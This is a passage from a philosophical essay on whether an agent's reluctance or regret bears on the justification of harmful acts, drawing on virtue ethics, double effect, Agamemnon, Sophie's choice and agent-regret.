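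Wołk broadly sides with Scanlon, but he thinks Scanlon's argument counts only against an absolutist version of double effect, on which aiming at an innocent person's death is always wrong. None of the critics Wołk considers defends that version. Wołk also argues that Scanlon's own account does not depend on refuting the doctrine, because Scanlon can explain the difference between the two raids by what would justify them. In war, the destruction of a munitions factory can justify deadly force if the attackers take care and the civilian deaths are proportionate, but the demoralising effect of civilian deaths cannot. Wołk's reply to Wedgwood is weaker. He suggests that double effect would excuse a man who drinks a third glass of wine at a party and then crashes his car, because the man did not intend the crash. But the doctrine also requires that the good effect outweigh the bad, and the pleasure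 of a glass of wine hardly outweighs the risk of a crash.

Melissa Moschella, another critic, argues in *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* that the principle looks arbitrary only when philosophers detach it from Aquinas's wider moral theory. Wołk answers that people who have never studied that theory use the principle on its own. The American Medical Association, for instance, accepts pain relief that may hasten death if the goal is to relieve suffering and not to cause death. Under this standard, a doctor may give the drug to relieve pain even if she is privately glad to be rid of a difficult patient, but she may not give it in order to kill, even if she weeps as she does it.

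The two officials also get the same verdict, because neither needs the farm to suffer. The town would be just as safe if the water somehow spared the crops. A critic might reply that flooding a farm is too close to ruining it for the ruin to count as a side effect. Philosophers call this the closeness problem, and they disagree about how to solve it. But any solution will apply to both officials, because they have the same plan.

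## Theories that define right action by the agent's character

Virtue ethics is a family of moral theories that start from good character rather than from duties or consequences. Some virtue ethicists also define right action by character, so that the inner state of the agent, or of an imagined good person, determines whether an act is right. If any theory can justify the reluctant official's act but not the glad official's, it should be one that defines right action this way.

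### Slote's agent-based theory

The American philosopher Michael Slote holds the most direct version of this view. In *Morals from Motives* (2001), he argues that acts get their moral status entirely from the motives, traits or people behind them. According to van Zyl's *In defence of agent-based virtue ethics*, Slote's criterion is roughly that an act is right if and only if it expresses a virtuous motive, or at least expresses no vicious one. One attraction of his view is that it reduces the role of luck. Slote complains that if we judge acts only by their effects, we cannot tell admirable acts from accidentally useful ones, such as a lucky slip on a banana peel.

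Slote has two standards, as Kawall (2014) explains in *Qualified Agent and Agent-Based Virtue Ethics and the Problems of Right Action*. A right or admirable act requires good overall motivation. A morally acceptable act need only come from benevolence or caring, or at least not from malice or "indifference to humanity". The second standard is the one that bears on justification, since "acceptable" here means permissible.

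Both officials open the gate because they want to save the town, which is a caring motive. Neither the glad official's enjoyment nor the reluctant official's dread moves him to act, so both acts are acceptable. Both embezzlers take the money for a bigger house and are indifferent to the pensioners, so both act wrongly. The remorse came after the theft, so it wasn't part of the motive. Even on a theory that judges acts by their motives, reluctance and remorse make no difference in these cases.

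By "overall motivation", however, Slote means a person's general disposition, not only their motives on one occasion. If the official enjoys floods because other people's losses never trouble him, Slote could deny that his act is admirable, and perhaps even that it is acceptable. But the fault would then be his general indifference, which a reluctant official could share if she were reluctant only because she liked this one farmer. Kawall also finds the requirement of good overall motivation too demanding. Suppose two people save a drowning child for the same good reasons and at the same risk, but one of them is occasionally a little callous elsewhere in his life. It is hard to believe that only the other person's rescue is admirable.

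### The rescuer at the pool

Ramon Das devised a well-known counterexample to Slote, which *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* (2020) uses to test later versions of the theory. A man saves the young child of a woman he is dating from drowning in a swimming pool. He doesn't care about the child and only wants to impress the mother so that she will sleep with him. Most people would say he did the right thing for a bad reason. On Slote's criterion, he acted wrongly because his only motive was bad.

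Slote accepts this kind of verdict in a similar case from Henry Sidgwick, in which a prosecutor tries to convict a defendant, as his job requires, but does so out of malice. Slote says that the prosecutor acts wrongly but still has a duty to prosecute, since dropping the case would show too little concern for his job. Michael Brady replies that this leads to a paradox. If the prosecutor has a duty to prosecute because not prosecuting would be wrong, then he must also have a duty not to prosecute, because prosecuting from malice would be wrong.

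Van Zyl removes the paradox by separating whether an act is right from whether the agent ought to do it. The agent's actual motives determine whether his act is right, but he ought to do whatever a virtuous person would characteristically choose in the circumstances. The prosecutor therefore ought to prosecute, and the man at the pool ought to pull the child out, although both act wrongly when they do so from their actual motives. This is one of the views on which a person can do wrong in doing what he ought to do, so calling an act "wrong" in this sense doesn't imply that he should have refrained.

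Slote's theory also conflicts with the principle that "ought" implies "can" because, as Ross argued, we can't choose our motives on the spot. Daniel Doviak imagines a cruel man who will either hurt someone out of malice or hold back purely out of fear of prison. Slote's reply to such cases is that a malevolent man who holds back does not express his malevolence. But the fear is a bad motive too, so, as Kawall points out, Slote's standard makes it unacceptable for this man even to leave his victim alone.

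Doviak's own solution is to score an act's motives. Each virtue that the act expresses scores up to 1, and each vice down to −1. The right act is the option with the highest total. For example, a donation that scores 0.5 for benevolence and −0.4 for unhealthy pride totals 0.1. The man at the pool does right to save the child, because letting it drown would express callousness as well as the vice in his designs on the mother.

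Doviak compares the options open to each person, so the reluctant official's sorrow for the farmer could raise her score without making the glad official's act wrong. The glad official can open the gate gladly, or he can leave it shut and show callousness towards a whole town. Opening it is therefore right for him too. The verdict would change only if he could also open it sorrowfully, because opening it gladly would then no longer be his best option. *Assessing Recent Agent-Based Approaches to Right Action (and More)* criticises this feature of the view. If the man at the pool could also have saved the child out of smug righteousness, a slightly less deplorable motive, Doviak would have to say that saving the child in order to seduce the mother was wrong.

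### Replacing motives with intentions

In *Acting with Good Intentions*, Fink tries to solve the problem of choice by judging intentions rather than motives, since you can decide to try to save a drowning child even if you can't decide to care about it. On Fink's account, an act is right if the situation calls for a certain virtue and the act meets that virtue's requirements. Whether it meets them depends partly on what the agent is trying to do. A nurse who feels nothing for her patients can still act benevolently if she tries to meet their needs for their own sake.

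Fink concludes from this that the man at the pool does "the wrong thing for the wrong reason", because he saves the child as a means of seducing its mother when he ought to save the child as an end in itself. But it is unclear that he can, because if a person's motive and ultimate intention have the same content, as Sverdlik holds, a man whose only motive is seduction can't have the rescue as his ultimate aim. Fink answers that people may be able to act without any motive, a view he associates with Jean-Paul Sartre. He admits that his account presupposes this view, which he doesn't try to prove. Philosophers who think that an action must by definition have a desire among its causes will reject the view.

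Fink also allows an act to be both justified and wrong. If a teacher fails a student who deserves to fail, but does it to make her suffer, Fink thinks the teacher is "completely justified" in failing her and yet does something wrong because of that aim. The officials share an aim, so on Fink's account neither the dread nor the gladness affects whether opening the gate is right.

Foreman (2014), in *An Agent-Centered Account of Rightness*, evaluates acts by attitudes, and suggests that the value of things determines which attitudes towards them are appropriate. Reluctance fits more easily into this kind of theory. If the farmer's loss makes gladness inappropriate, that might count against the glad official's act. But a defender would still have to show that the appropriate attitude includes distress as well as giving the loss its full weight.

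### What Hursthouse's virtuous agent does

In *On Virtue Ethics* (1999), Rosalind Hursthouse proposes that an act is right if and only if a virtuous agent, acting in character, would do it in the circumstances, regardless of the actual agent's motives. She makes an exception for tragic dilemmas, which mar even a virtuous agent's life whatever she chooses. In such cases, a *decision* is right if a virtuous agent would make it, but the *act* may be too terrible to count as right or good.

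The floodgate is probably not a tragic dilemma, since a good official can flood a farm, do what she can for the farmer, and still live well. Suppose she would open the gate with regret. Whether the glad official acts rightly then depends on whether her regret is part of what she does or only describes how she does it. If it is part of what she does, he does something else and does not act rightly. Otherwise, he does the same thing and acts rightly.

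The second reading has some support. Kawall (2021), in *Virtue Ethics, Narrative, and Revisionary Accounts of Rightness*, cites a passage on dilemmas that have a right answer, where Hursthouse includes "much painful thought", "feeling deep regret" and making restitution in her description of "what is done". But in a 2006 essay that Kawall discusses, she also allows a loose sense in which someone can act rightly without being well motivated. The glad official might act rightly in the loose sense but not in the strict one.

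Hursthouse's description combines a feeling with two kinds of conduct. An official who didn't think carefully or refused to compensate the farmer would differ from the virtuous official in ways that matter, whatever he felt. We can isolate the feeling by supposing that the glad official thinks just as carefully and compensates the farmer. If regret is part of what a virtuous agent does, he still fails to act rightly. But he can't make himself feel regret, so if "not right" meant "forbidden", he would have to let the town flood. This reading is therefore plausible only if an act can fail to be right without being forbidden.

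Regret has a different role in tragic dilemmas. Van Zyl, in *Can virtuous people emerge from tragic dilemmas having acted well?*, quotes Hursthouse as saying that a virtuous agent acts "with immense regret and pain instead of indifferently or gladly". Hursthouse says this is why the virtuous agent does not act badly, whereas a vicious person does. But she also says that the virtuous agent's act is not good, however unwilling the agent is. So reluctance can help determine whether an agent acts badly, but it can't make a terrible act right.

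Van Zyl thinks that Hursthouse should go further and say that the virtuous agent acts well. She didn't create the dilemma, makes the right decision for a good reason, wants to prevent a greater evil, and feels appropriate sorrow. If we refuse to call her act right because it ruins her life, we let bad luck count against it. Van Zyl treats sorrow as part of acting well, so a person who made the same decision gladly would lack one of the things that make the virtuous agent's act praiseworthy, though it would not follow that he should have decided differently.

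### Agamemnon and Iphigenia

Aeschylus's tragedy *Agamemnon* (458 BC) contains the best-known example of a person who goes from reluctance to eagerness. Agamemnon, one of the two leaders of the Greek army, wants to sail from Aulis to Troy, but the goddess Artemis has sent winds that keep the fleet in port. A prophet announces that the fleet can sail only if Agamemnon sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia. He hesitates, and then kills her.

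Nussbaum (2001), in *Aeschylus and practical conflict*, a chapter of *The Fragility of Goodness*, argues that sacrificing Iphigenia is clearly Agamemnon's better choice in the world of the play. The men are already starving, and if the fleet stays where it is, everyone will die, including Iphigenia. He would also be deserting an expedition that Zeus commanded. At first he weeps and asks which option is without evil, but once he has decided, he declares it right and holy to desire the sacrifice passionately. On Nussbaum's reading, the chorus blames him less for choosing to kill his daughter than for this change of heart. He could have carried out the same decision with revulsion, and so stayed loyal to the value of her life.

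Jackson and Vermaak note in *Blaming Agamemnon* that Nussbaum's reading requires emotions to have a rational role, a view she attributes to Aristotle. If emotions simply happened to people, it would be unfair to blame Agamemnon for his eagerness to sacrifice his daughter. On Nussbaum's reading, his eagerness involves a mistake about what he is doing, because he thinks that since the sacrifice is the better choice, he may also want it wholeheartedly. In the interview *Martha Nussbaum: Applying the Lessons of Ancient Greece*, she told the journalist Bill Moyers that Agamemnon "pretty clearly has to sacrifice his daughter" but has no right to think that all is therefore well.

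An Agamemnon who felt revulsion to the end would make the same choice as the eager one, and if Nussbaum is right about that choice, so would a virtuous agent. By Hursthouse's standard, the killing is too terrible to count as right in either case, but the eager father also acts badly. Nussbaum says that tragedies treat such acts as real wrongdoing even when good people do them, so she allows an act to be the better choice and still wrong. On her view, the revolted father's reluctance does not remove the wrong of the killing, and the other father's eagerness is a further fault.

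Jackson and Vermaak agree with Nussbaum that Agamemnon makes the right decision, but they find little evidence that the chorus blames him for his emotions. The chorus voices several points of view and need not be consistent, so it might accept that the decision was correct and still recoil from the killing, as people do from a terrible event. Jackson and Vermaak also suggest that Agamemnon may have had to turn himself into a monster because he was a sensitive man. If so, his eagerness might be how a reluctant person managed to go through with the killing, and an observer could easily mistake it for indifference.

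Chappell (2023), in *Agamemnon at Aulis*, thinks that Nussbaum and others make Agamemnon too innocent, and reads the scene as a step in the corruption of his character. She also raises a more basic problem, which is that a modern reader might deny that he has any obligation to destroy Troy or to kill a girl to appease a goddess. If he has none, the sacrifice was never the better choice, and it would have been unjustified however much he hated it. The example therefore isolates his attitude only for readers who accept the gods' demands as the play presents them.

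### Guidance and assessment

Hursthouse can condemn how Agamemnon acts without condemning his decision because she distinguishes action guidance from action assessment. As van Zyl explains, action guidance concerns what a person should do, and action assessment concerns whether her act was good, in the sense that it deserves praise and she can be proud of it. The two judgments usually agree, but in a tragic dilemma a person can do what she should and still have no reason to be proud of it.

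Daniel Russell uses the same distinction to defend Hursthouse against Robert Johnson's example of a habitual liar who tries to reform by keeping a journal of his lies. Keeping the journal seems right, but a fully virtuous person would have no lies to record. According to van Zyl (2011), in *What About Ought?*, Russell answers that the liar ought to keep the journal, but that doing so isn't "right", because a right act is a fine or praiseworthy one. Russell could similarly say that the glad official ought to open the gate even if opening it gladly isn't right, which removes the absurd implication that he should let the town flood.

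Van Zyl objects that Russell has not yet explained what people *ought* to do. Telling the liar to do what a virtuous person would do doesn't help, since a virtuous person would never be in his position. Russell suggests that flawed people should attend to the reasons that virtuous people respond to, but those reasons can mislead them. A virtuous person might accept a party invitation because it would be lovely to see everyone, but a man who is likely to get drunk, steal something or lose his temper should stay at home. Van Zyl suggests that flawed people should concentrate on avoiding what vicious people characteristically do. For the glad official, this might mean not opening the gate wider than necessary and not forgetting to warn the farmer, both of which he can manage while enjoying himself.

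### Whether "right" just means "excellent"

The distinction between guidance and assessment makes Hursthouse's view easier to accept, but it may also change what "right" means. Kawall argues that Hursthouse and Russell now use "right" to mean "excellent" or "praiseworthy", whereas most moral philosophers use it to mean "obligatory" or "permissible". These concepts differ because an act can be more or less praiseworthy, but we don't usually call one act more permissible than another. Permission and obligation are also interdefinable, since an act is permissible if and only if there is no obligation not to do it. Praiseworthiness has no such connection with obligation. Other philosophers already have the idea of a praiseworthy act, so Kawall asks why virtue ethicists don't use that word.

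If we replace "right" with "excellent", much of the dispute with Mill and Scanlon disappears. Both can accept that saving a town with proper sorrow for the farmer can be more admirable than doing it with relish. Mill could count the difference when judging the agent, and Scanlon could treat any difference in the agents' reasons as part of the act's meaning. Neither would have to conclude that the official who gladly opened the gate should have left it shut.

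Kawall also doubts that Hursthouse has the right account of excellence. He imagines a battlefield surgeon who must amputate a soldier's legs without anaesthetic and is haunted by it afterwards. Hursthouse describes a right act as one that an agent can be proud of, rather than unhappy about, and would seek out occasions to do. The surgeon's act hardly seems to qualify, yet his distress seems to make it more admirable. Kawall worries that Hursthouse's approach is self-absorbed, because it makes the rightness of an act depend on how it affects the agent's life rather than on what the patient suffers.

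A change of vocabulary would not settle everything, because Slote's standard for *acceptable* acts is explicitly about permissibility. When Doviak's cruel man leaves his victim alone out of fear, Mill would say that he does what he ought to do, while by Slote's standard even his restraint is unacceptable. Mill's answer is more plausible, since the victim is entitled to be left alone whatever the man's reasons. But this disagreement is about motives, and the two officials have the same motive.

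In *A Virtue Ethical Account of Right Action*, Swanton (2001) allows an agent's feelings to bear on whether an act is right. She separates rightness from praiseworthiness, so Kawall's complaint doesn't apply to her. She holds that an act is right if it is virtuous overall, and virtuous in some respect if it achieves the aim, or "target", of a particular virtue. Some targets are purely external. A just act, for instance, might only have to follow fair rules. Others include the agent's inner state, depending on the context. A large donation to people in great need can be generous even if the donor gives it with bad grace. In a more personal setting, where the recipient notices the bad grace, we may deny that the same gift is generous.

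Swanton gives the example of a reluctant agent in New Zealand who poisons possums with cyanide to protect coastal pohutukawa trees, and suffers mental anguish over it. One observer calls the act cruel because of what it does to the animals. Another, who knows about the anguish, says the act hurts the possums but isn't cruel. Swanton takes this to show that "cruel" sometimes refers to the agent's inner state and sometimes doesn't. Since she calls acts wrong when they are vicious overall, a feeling that makes an act cruel could help make it wrong.

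This would make no difference in the floodgate case. The town's need is great, and Swanton's remarks about donations suggest that the target in such a case is to meet that need. But it might matter when a harm is optional and the reasons for and against it are close. If the trees are only just worth the possums' deaths, someone could argue that laying the poison is permissible for an anguished person but not for a gleeful one. This would be an argument for making reluctance a condition of justifying optional harms.

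The argument depends on whether cruelty that is only a feeling counts against doing the act or only against the person who does it. The possums die in the same way whoever lays the bait. It makes some sense to tell the gleeful poisoner to let somebody else do it, since the trees would still survive. If nobody else is available, the same advice means giving up the trees to keep him from enjoying himself. That would spare the possums, but it would reverse a decision that was correct on every other ground.

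## Regret after doing the right thing

Kawall's battlefield surgeon is right to amputate, yet the operation haunts him. So far, distress like his has counted at most in favour of the person who feels it. But it might also be evidence about the act. If it is fitting for someone to feel terrible about what she did, perhaps she did something wrong, even though she chose correctly. The argument runs as follows:

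1. Sometimes a person in a moral conflict makes the correct choice, all things considered.
2. It is still fitting for her to feel distress at herself for what she did.
3. Such distress is fitting only if she did wrong.
4. Therefore, a person can do wrong in making the correct choice.

Philosophers use the term "moral remainder" for what someone still owes, or fittingly feels, after settling a conflict of duties correctly. Hursthouse (1995) complains in *Fallacies and moral dilemmas* that utilitarians and their opponents both tend to overlook it. The argument that treats the remainder as a sign of wrongdoing is about regret, which comes after the act, but it extends to reluctance. If the official ought to feel bad tomorrow about what she did to the farmer, she has the same reason to feel bad tonight about what she is going to do to him.

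### The "ought" that loses

The argument goes back to Bernard Williams, who in *Ethical Consistency* (1965) compared moral conflicts with conflicts of belief and of desire. Lane (2025), in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, illustrates the comparison with the weather. If you believe tomorrow will be sunny all day and also believe there will be a thunderstorm, you have to give up one of the beliefs. But if you want sun for the beach and a storm because you enjoy watching rain from the patio, you can decide that you want the sun more and still want the storm.

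Williams thought that conflicting moral "oughts" are like conflicting desires. When someone acts on one of them, the other survives, and she acknowledges it by feeling distress. Even if Agamemnon was right to sacrifice Iphigenia, Williams wrote, only a "glib moralist" would call him irrational for lying awake at night. Williams added that a man who is distressed at having done something he generally thinks he ought not to do will probably think that he has done what he ought not to have done. The third step of the argument comes from this remark, but the remark is more cautious. It describes how the man is likely to see his act, and he could be mistaken.

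There is also a logical objection to the idea that both "oughts" survive. Beirlaen (2011), in *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought*, shows how a contradiction follows from four claims:

- The agent ought to do A, and she ought to do B.
- She cannot do both.
- If she ought to do A and ought to do B, then she ought to do both. (Logicians call this "agglomeration".)
- If she cannot do both, then it is not the case that she ought to do both, because "ought" implies "can".

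Williams gave up agglomeration, the principle that if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. He observed that people in this situation think they ought to do each thing, but not that they ought to do both. Beirlaen considers giving up the principle too drastic. Suppose the law requires Smith either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service, and Smith, a pacifist, ought not to fight. We naturally conclude that he ought to perform alternative service, but in standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation, that inference depends on combining the two obligations. Beirlaen proposes that we combine obligations only when the person can fulfil both. His rule lets us draw the conclusion about Smith without generating a contradiction about Agamemnon. However, it shows only that two conflicting "oughts" *can* both be true, not that the one not acted on is still true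 after the agent has made the right choice.

Ross, by contrast, held that conflicting duties are "prima facie", meaning that each would bind the agent if nothing outweighed it, and that only one is her actual duty. Williams objected that the agent should then feel something like relief, since she has avoided a moral mistake. But Williams overlooks the difference between outweighing a reason and cancelling it, which Kahn (2011) uses to explain moral conflict in *Conflict, Regret, and Modern Moral Philosophy*. If I promise to meet you for lunch and you release me from the promise, you cancel my reason to turn up. If I instead miss lunch to help an injured cyclist, his injury outweighs my reason, but you are still sitting alone in the restaurant. I have something to be sorry about, even though it is hard to see what I have done wrong.

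Fives (2024) argues in *Moral obligation as a conclusive reason* that Williams needs a further step to explain why anyone should regret not acting on a defeated reason. Some defeated reasons give no cause for regret. If two investments differ only in that one returns $100,000 and the other $50,000, someone who picks the first has no reason to regret passing up the second. So defenders of unavoidable wrongdoing must explain how moral conflicts differ from such cases, and why the difference amounts to a *wrong*.

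### Sophie's choice

Lane presents the problem as a conflict between two intuitions. The first is that an act that is morally right, all things considered, cannot also be morally wrong. The second is that in some conflicts of obligation, it is appropriate for a person to have negative feelings about herself even though she made the correct moral decision. The two are compatible unless we also assume that such feelings are appropriate only after wrongdoing.

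The best-known support for the second intuition comes from William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice* (1979). A Nazi guard forces Sophie to choose which of her two children will live, and if she refuses, both will die. She clearly ought to save one of them. Suppose she has no more reason to save one than the other. Then she is obligated to save either child, and she does so whichever one she names. By Lane's first principle, she does nothing wrong. But she consigns a child to death, and it seems crass to treat her feelings about this as a mistake, like a man's fear of a snake that turns out to be plastic.

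If Sophie did wrong, the wrong may have been failing to protect one of her children, or taking part in the guard's selection at all. Both are dreadful, but she could not have avoided either by doing something better. She had no way to protect both children, and refusing to choose would have killed the child she saved.

If another mother made the same choice and felt untroubled afterward, we would be appalled and doubt that she loved her children, but we would not think that she should have let both of them die. Williams explained his interest in the emotions partly by saying that what someone feels has a good deal to do with "whether he is an admirable human being or not". The untroubled mother is not admirable by that standard, but the standard applies to people, not to their acts.

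Lane gives his first principle the benefit of the doubt. Like the principle that if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then A is better than C, it makes no specific value judgement. Self-interest, emotion, culture and evolution are therefore unlikely to have distorted it, whereas emotion could easily distort our thinking about Sophie. The principle also fits the common idea that luck cannot determine how well we act morally. If Sophie does wrong whatever she does, she does wrong because a guard happened to pick on her. These are good reasons to trust the principle, but they don't establish which sense of "wrong" it involves, and some philosophers accept it in one sense and reject it in another.

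### The case for unavoidable wrongdoing

One of them is Gowans (1994), who argues in *Innocence Lost* that our responsibilities to different people can conflict, and that violating them is wrong even when they do. According to Lane, Gowans agrees that moral deliberation cannot require someone to do two incompatible things. A person who sincerely judges that she ought to do something intends to do it, and it is irrational to intend two things that she knows she can't do together. So in one sense, the correct conclusion of deliberation is never wrong. But Gowans thinks that an act can also be wrong because it transgresses a moral value, and the correct choice may be wrong in this second sense.

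Gowans can supply the step that Fives finds missing. Someone who takes the $100,000 gets everything the smaller investment would have given him, but Sophie's surviving child does not give her what she lost with the other. Gowans holds that our responsibilities to people come from each person's unique value and from our particular relationships with them. We can compare these responsibilities and decide which should guide us, but meeting one is no substitute for meeting another.

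This account convincingly explains why Sophie has something to regret, but a loss can be irreplaceable without involving a wrong. Someone who gives up the violin to become a doctor loses something medicine can't supply, yet she wrongs nobody. Gowans would say that Sophie owed her child protection, whereas the doctor owed nobody her violin playing. The question is then whether Sophie still owed the child protection when she could provide it only by letting her other child die. Lane finds it strange to say that a person has an obligation she ought not to act on, unless the obligation is merely prima facie, which Gowans denies. Lane also objects that the theory can't explain apparent wrongs that don't involve responsibilities to persons. Swanton's possum poisoner, for example, is in anguish about animals.

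In *Moral Failure*, a reply to critics of her book of the same name, Tessman (2016) distinguishes two kinds of moral requirement. Negotiable requirements concern values that we can replace or compensate for, and they lapse when something more important overrides them. Non-negotiable requirements remain binding even when nobody can fulfil them. We recognise impossible requirements intuitively, when we grasp both "I must" and "I can't". Some acts are also unthinkable, meaning that we must not even consider them. People who love each other want certain responses to be immediate, without weighing reasons. By this standard, the guard makes Sophie fail as soon as he gets her to compare her children.

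Tessman wants morality to assess what we do as well as guide it. She accepts that people need to know which option is best, but thinks someone who chooses the best of several awful options can still have failed. She hopes we will recognise the awfulness of what we do instead of feeling righteous about it.

However, Tessman's account makes it hard to check whether a sense of failure is accurate. If it is wrong even to question certain values, we can't test them by reasoning about them. She admits that this is dangerous, because ideology can shape intuitions and groups sometimes treat other people as threats to what they hold sacred. A woman whose family taught her that marrying outside their religion was unthinkable might do so happily and still feel that she had violated a sacred requirement. Her distress would feel like Sophie's, but few of us would conclude that she had done wrong.

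Tessman also has to deny that "ought" implies "can". Some experiments seem to support her, but mainly in cases where people are to blame for being unable to do something. Lane describes a 2016 study in which Chituc and colleagues gave people short stories about someone who was unable to do something, such as meet a friend on time. In one experiment, 60% of respondents said that a person who was to blame for being unable to keep a promise still ought to keep it. People tended not to say this when the inability was outside the person's control, so the study offers little support for saying that Sophie had an impossible obligation.

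Few people who think Sophie did wrong want to blame her. LSE's *Rocks and Hard Places*, a blog post that defends impossible moral requirements, discusses a woman who had to choose between killing patients without their consent and abandoning them. According to the post, assuming she chose the better option, we can't rightly blame her, but her feeling that she failed "isn't misplaced". This view is humane, but it narrows the disagreement. If the woman is not to blame and should not have acted differently, the remaining claim is that she violated something of real value. Someone who denies that she did wrong can still agree that she did something terrible to her patients.

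Conklin (2020), in *A Unified Framework for Moral Appraisal*, separates justification from wrongness. Most theorists hold what Conklin calls a "vindicatory" account, on which an act is justified if and only if it is not wrong. Conklin defends an "adequacy" account, on which an act can be wrong but justified because it meets other important moral demands. The example is Orestes, whose mother has murdered his father. He has a duty to avenge his father and a duty not to kill his mother. Apollo reveals that revenge is the better choice, yet the Erinyes, the goddesses of vengeance, torment Orestes for killing her. Conklin would call the killing both permissible and wrong.

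Conklin's theory, which separates permissibility from wrongness, also makes permissibility depend partly on motive. An act is impermissible if its wrongness is what motivates the agent, so it would be impermissible for an official to open the gate because he wanted to wrong the farmer. But the reluctant official and the glad one both act to save the town, so even this theory treats them alike.

### Whether fitting distress requires a wrong

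The simplest objection to the argument, which Lane attributes to Kai Nielsen, is that people often feel guilty without being guilty. This is true, but the argument depends on the distress being *fitting*, and Lane points out that observers who know all the facts agree that it is. Earl Conee suggests that guilt may be appropriate only relative to the person's own moral beliefs. If you believe you must repay every debt, it makes sense for you to feel guilty about defaulting, even when defaulting was the best thing to do. Lane replies that observers who don't share the person's beliefs also find the distress appropriate, and that Conee assumes no wrong occurred.

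Lane relies heavily on observers' agreement that Sophie's distress is appropriate, but "appropriate" is ambiguous. We may mean that her distress accurately represents what she did, or that we would think badly of a mother who didn't feel it. The second claim can be true even if the first is false, because a feeling can show that someone is loving and conscientious without being accurate. Lane's argument depends on the first claim, but much of what makes the example powerful supports only the second.

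Terrance McConnell accepts that the distress is fitting but thinks it is regret about a bad state of affairs. Lane objects that anyone can regret a state of affairs, whereas Sophie's feelings are about herself. We can't settle the matter by examining the feeling more closely. Lane draws on Jenefer Robinson's theory that an emotion begins with a rough, automatic reaction, which thought then refines. Sophie's reaction is painful and directed at herself, but nothing in the reaction itself identifies it as guilt.

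### The lorry driver

Agent-regret, unlike remorse, does not require fault. Williams illustrates it in his essay *Moral Luck* with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Anyone who hears about the accident can regret it, but the driver will feel differently from any spectator, even one sitting next to him in the cab. He may also want to offer some kind of restitution. Friends will rightly try to comfort him by getting him to see the accident more as a spectator would, but we would have doubts about a driver who came to see it that way too easily.

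If the driver's feeling is fitting, the third step of the argument is false, since he is distressed about himself and did nothing wrong. Lane concludes that Sophie may be feeling agent-regret too, and that her distress therefore can't prove that she did wrong. A defender of the argument can make the weaker claim, as Gowans does, that wrongdoing best explains why her distress is fitting. The cases also differ, because the driver didn't choose to hit the child, whereas Sophie knew what would happen to the child she didn't save, and the official knows where the water will go. Agent-regret can be about intentional acts as well as accidents, but someone might think that knowingly sacrificing a person calls for something closer to guilt.

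People can feel agent-regret without regretting the result of what they did, as in cases Wojtowicz describes in *The Purity of Agent-Regret*. The official may likewise think that the night turned out as well as it could have, and still hate having been the one who turned the wheel.

In *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, Sussman asks why the driver should feel anything that a bystander with the same beliefs should not. If only luck separates the two, it is paradoxical that the driver should blame himself when nobody else should blame him. Sussman shows that we can explain much of our reaction without assuming that agent-regret is rational. Most of us are biased in our own favour, so a decent driver will take seriously the possibility that he was at fault until someone more impartial clears him. Withholding an apology one owes is also worse than offering one nobody needed. And if the grieving parents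 blame him at first, it would be cruel of him to argue. A driver who felt no agent-regret would more likely be superficial or arrogant than perfectly rational. On this explanation, agent-regret might be a mistake that good people tend to make.

Sussman nevertheless defends agent-regret. As the lorry approaches the child, the driver is an innocent threat to her, and she or a bystander could use force against him that would normally be wrong. They have become enemies through bad luck, though none of them is at fault. Once the danger is over, they need a way to acknowledge that they are no longer enemies, and since no ritual exists for this, they use the ritual of apology. This account fits the floodgate case quite well, because the official and the farmer are also on opposite sides for a night, though neither has done anything wrong.

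Sussman thinks that someone who lets one patient die to save five, or punishes her child for being cruel, should feel some reluctance, because she recognises the moral reasons she is overriding. She should not feel remorse, because she is doing nothing wrong. Sussman rejects the Aristotelian thesis that a virtuous person who is fully convinced that she must do something will do it wholeheartedly. He therefore thinks that the reluctant official responds better than the glad one, and that both are right to open the gate.

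### A virtue without a name

According to the philosopher Susan Wolf, the driver's response expresses an unnamed virtue, that of acknowledging in practice that our acts affect others in ways we neither intend nor foresee. Lane uses Wolf's idea to reconcile his two principles. In his view, Sophie's distress is agent-regret, through which she recognizes that she must take responsibility for what she has caused, even though she is not at fault. Lane thinks the person who caused the harm and the person who suffered it should work out together what taking responsibility requires.

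Sussman has doubts about the nameless virtue. He asks why it should concern the harm we cause more than the harm we fail to prevent. He also imagines a cyclist who accidentally knocks a child out of the path of a truck, and asks whether the cyclist should feel proud, as if he had done it on purpose. Finally, he suspects that if the virtue doesn't involve self-reproach, agent-regret becomes an ordinary wish not to have been involved, which the driver's friends could share on his behalf.

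One of Gowans's examples shows how his view differs from Lane's. Craig is hiking with his friend Roberto when they lose each other, and Craig breaks his arm. He meets two young women at a picnic area, but his appearance frightens them and they hurry back to their car. Fearing that nobody else will come for days, he grabs the keys to drive for help. Suppose he is right to do this. If he later said that his obligation to the women was only prima facie and that he need not worry about it, they would be outraged. Gowans can say that this is because the obligation survived and Craig violated it. Lane says it is because taking the car gave Craig new obligations, which he is ignoring.

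Lane's explanation is simpler, and it fits the way such cases usually end. If Craig returns the car, explains himself and makes up for the trouble he caused, the women may have nothing left to complain about. Lane's view is less satisfying in Sophie's case. She can't negotiate with her dead child about what she owes, and nothing she does could make up for the loss. A defender of unavoidable wrongdoing will say that this is why her distress never goes away. But grief may never go away either, and Sophie's inability to make up for the loss doesn't show that she did something wrong.

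### What the officials owe the farmer

If Gowans is right, the official wrongs the farmer by flooding his land, even though she ought to do it, and her reluctance is a response to a real wrong. For Tessman, whether she does wrong depends on what the farmer loses. Money can make up for a crop, so the requirement to protect it plausibly lapses when the town is in danger. If the water drowned his daughter, the official would have failed to meet a moral requirement, however good her reasons. Lane would say that she does no wrong in either case, provided that opening the gate is the right choice. Her reluctance is then a response to the farmer's loss and to what she will owe him.

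On each of these views, the glad official is in the same moral position as the reluctant one. The argument is about whether distress would be *fitting*, which depends on what an official does to the farmer and why. Both officials do the same thing for the same reason. If the reluctant official's distress accurately reflects a wrong, her colleague has committed the same wrong without noticing, and if it reflects a debt, he has the same debt.

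The argument from remainder is therefore an unpromising way to defend the idea that reluctance helps to justify an act. If the argument succeeds, the official's dread is, if anything, evidence that she is about to do something wrong. If it fails, her dread reflects a loss that already counted against opening the gate. In both cases, the danger to the town justifies her in opening the gate.

The glad official could still treat the farmer worse afterwards. Sussman suggests that a doctor who rightly neglects one patient to treat several others may owe that patient an explanation, and should listen to the patient's anger without taking offence. The official may owe the farmer something similar, along with compensation. He can probably do all this without distress, as long as he understands what the farmer lost. If he is too pleased with himself to listen, he wrongs the farmer in that later conversation,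 even though he was right to open the gate.

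## Politicians who do wrong for good reasons

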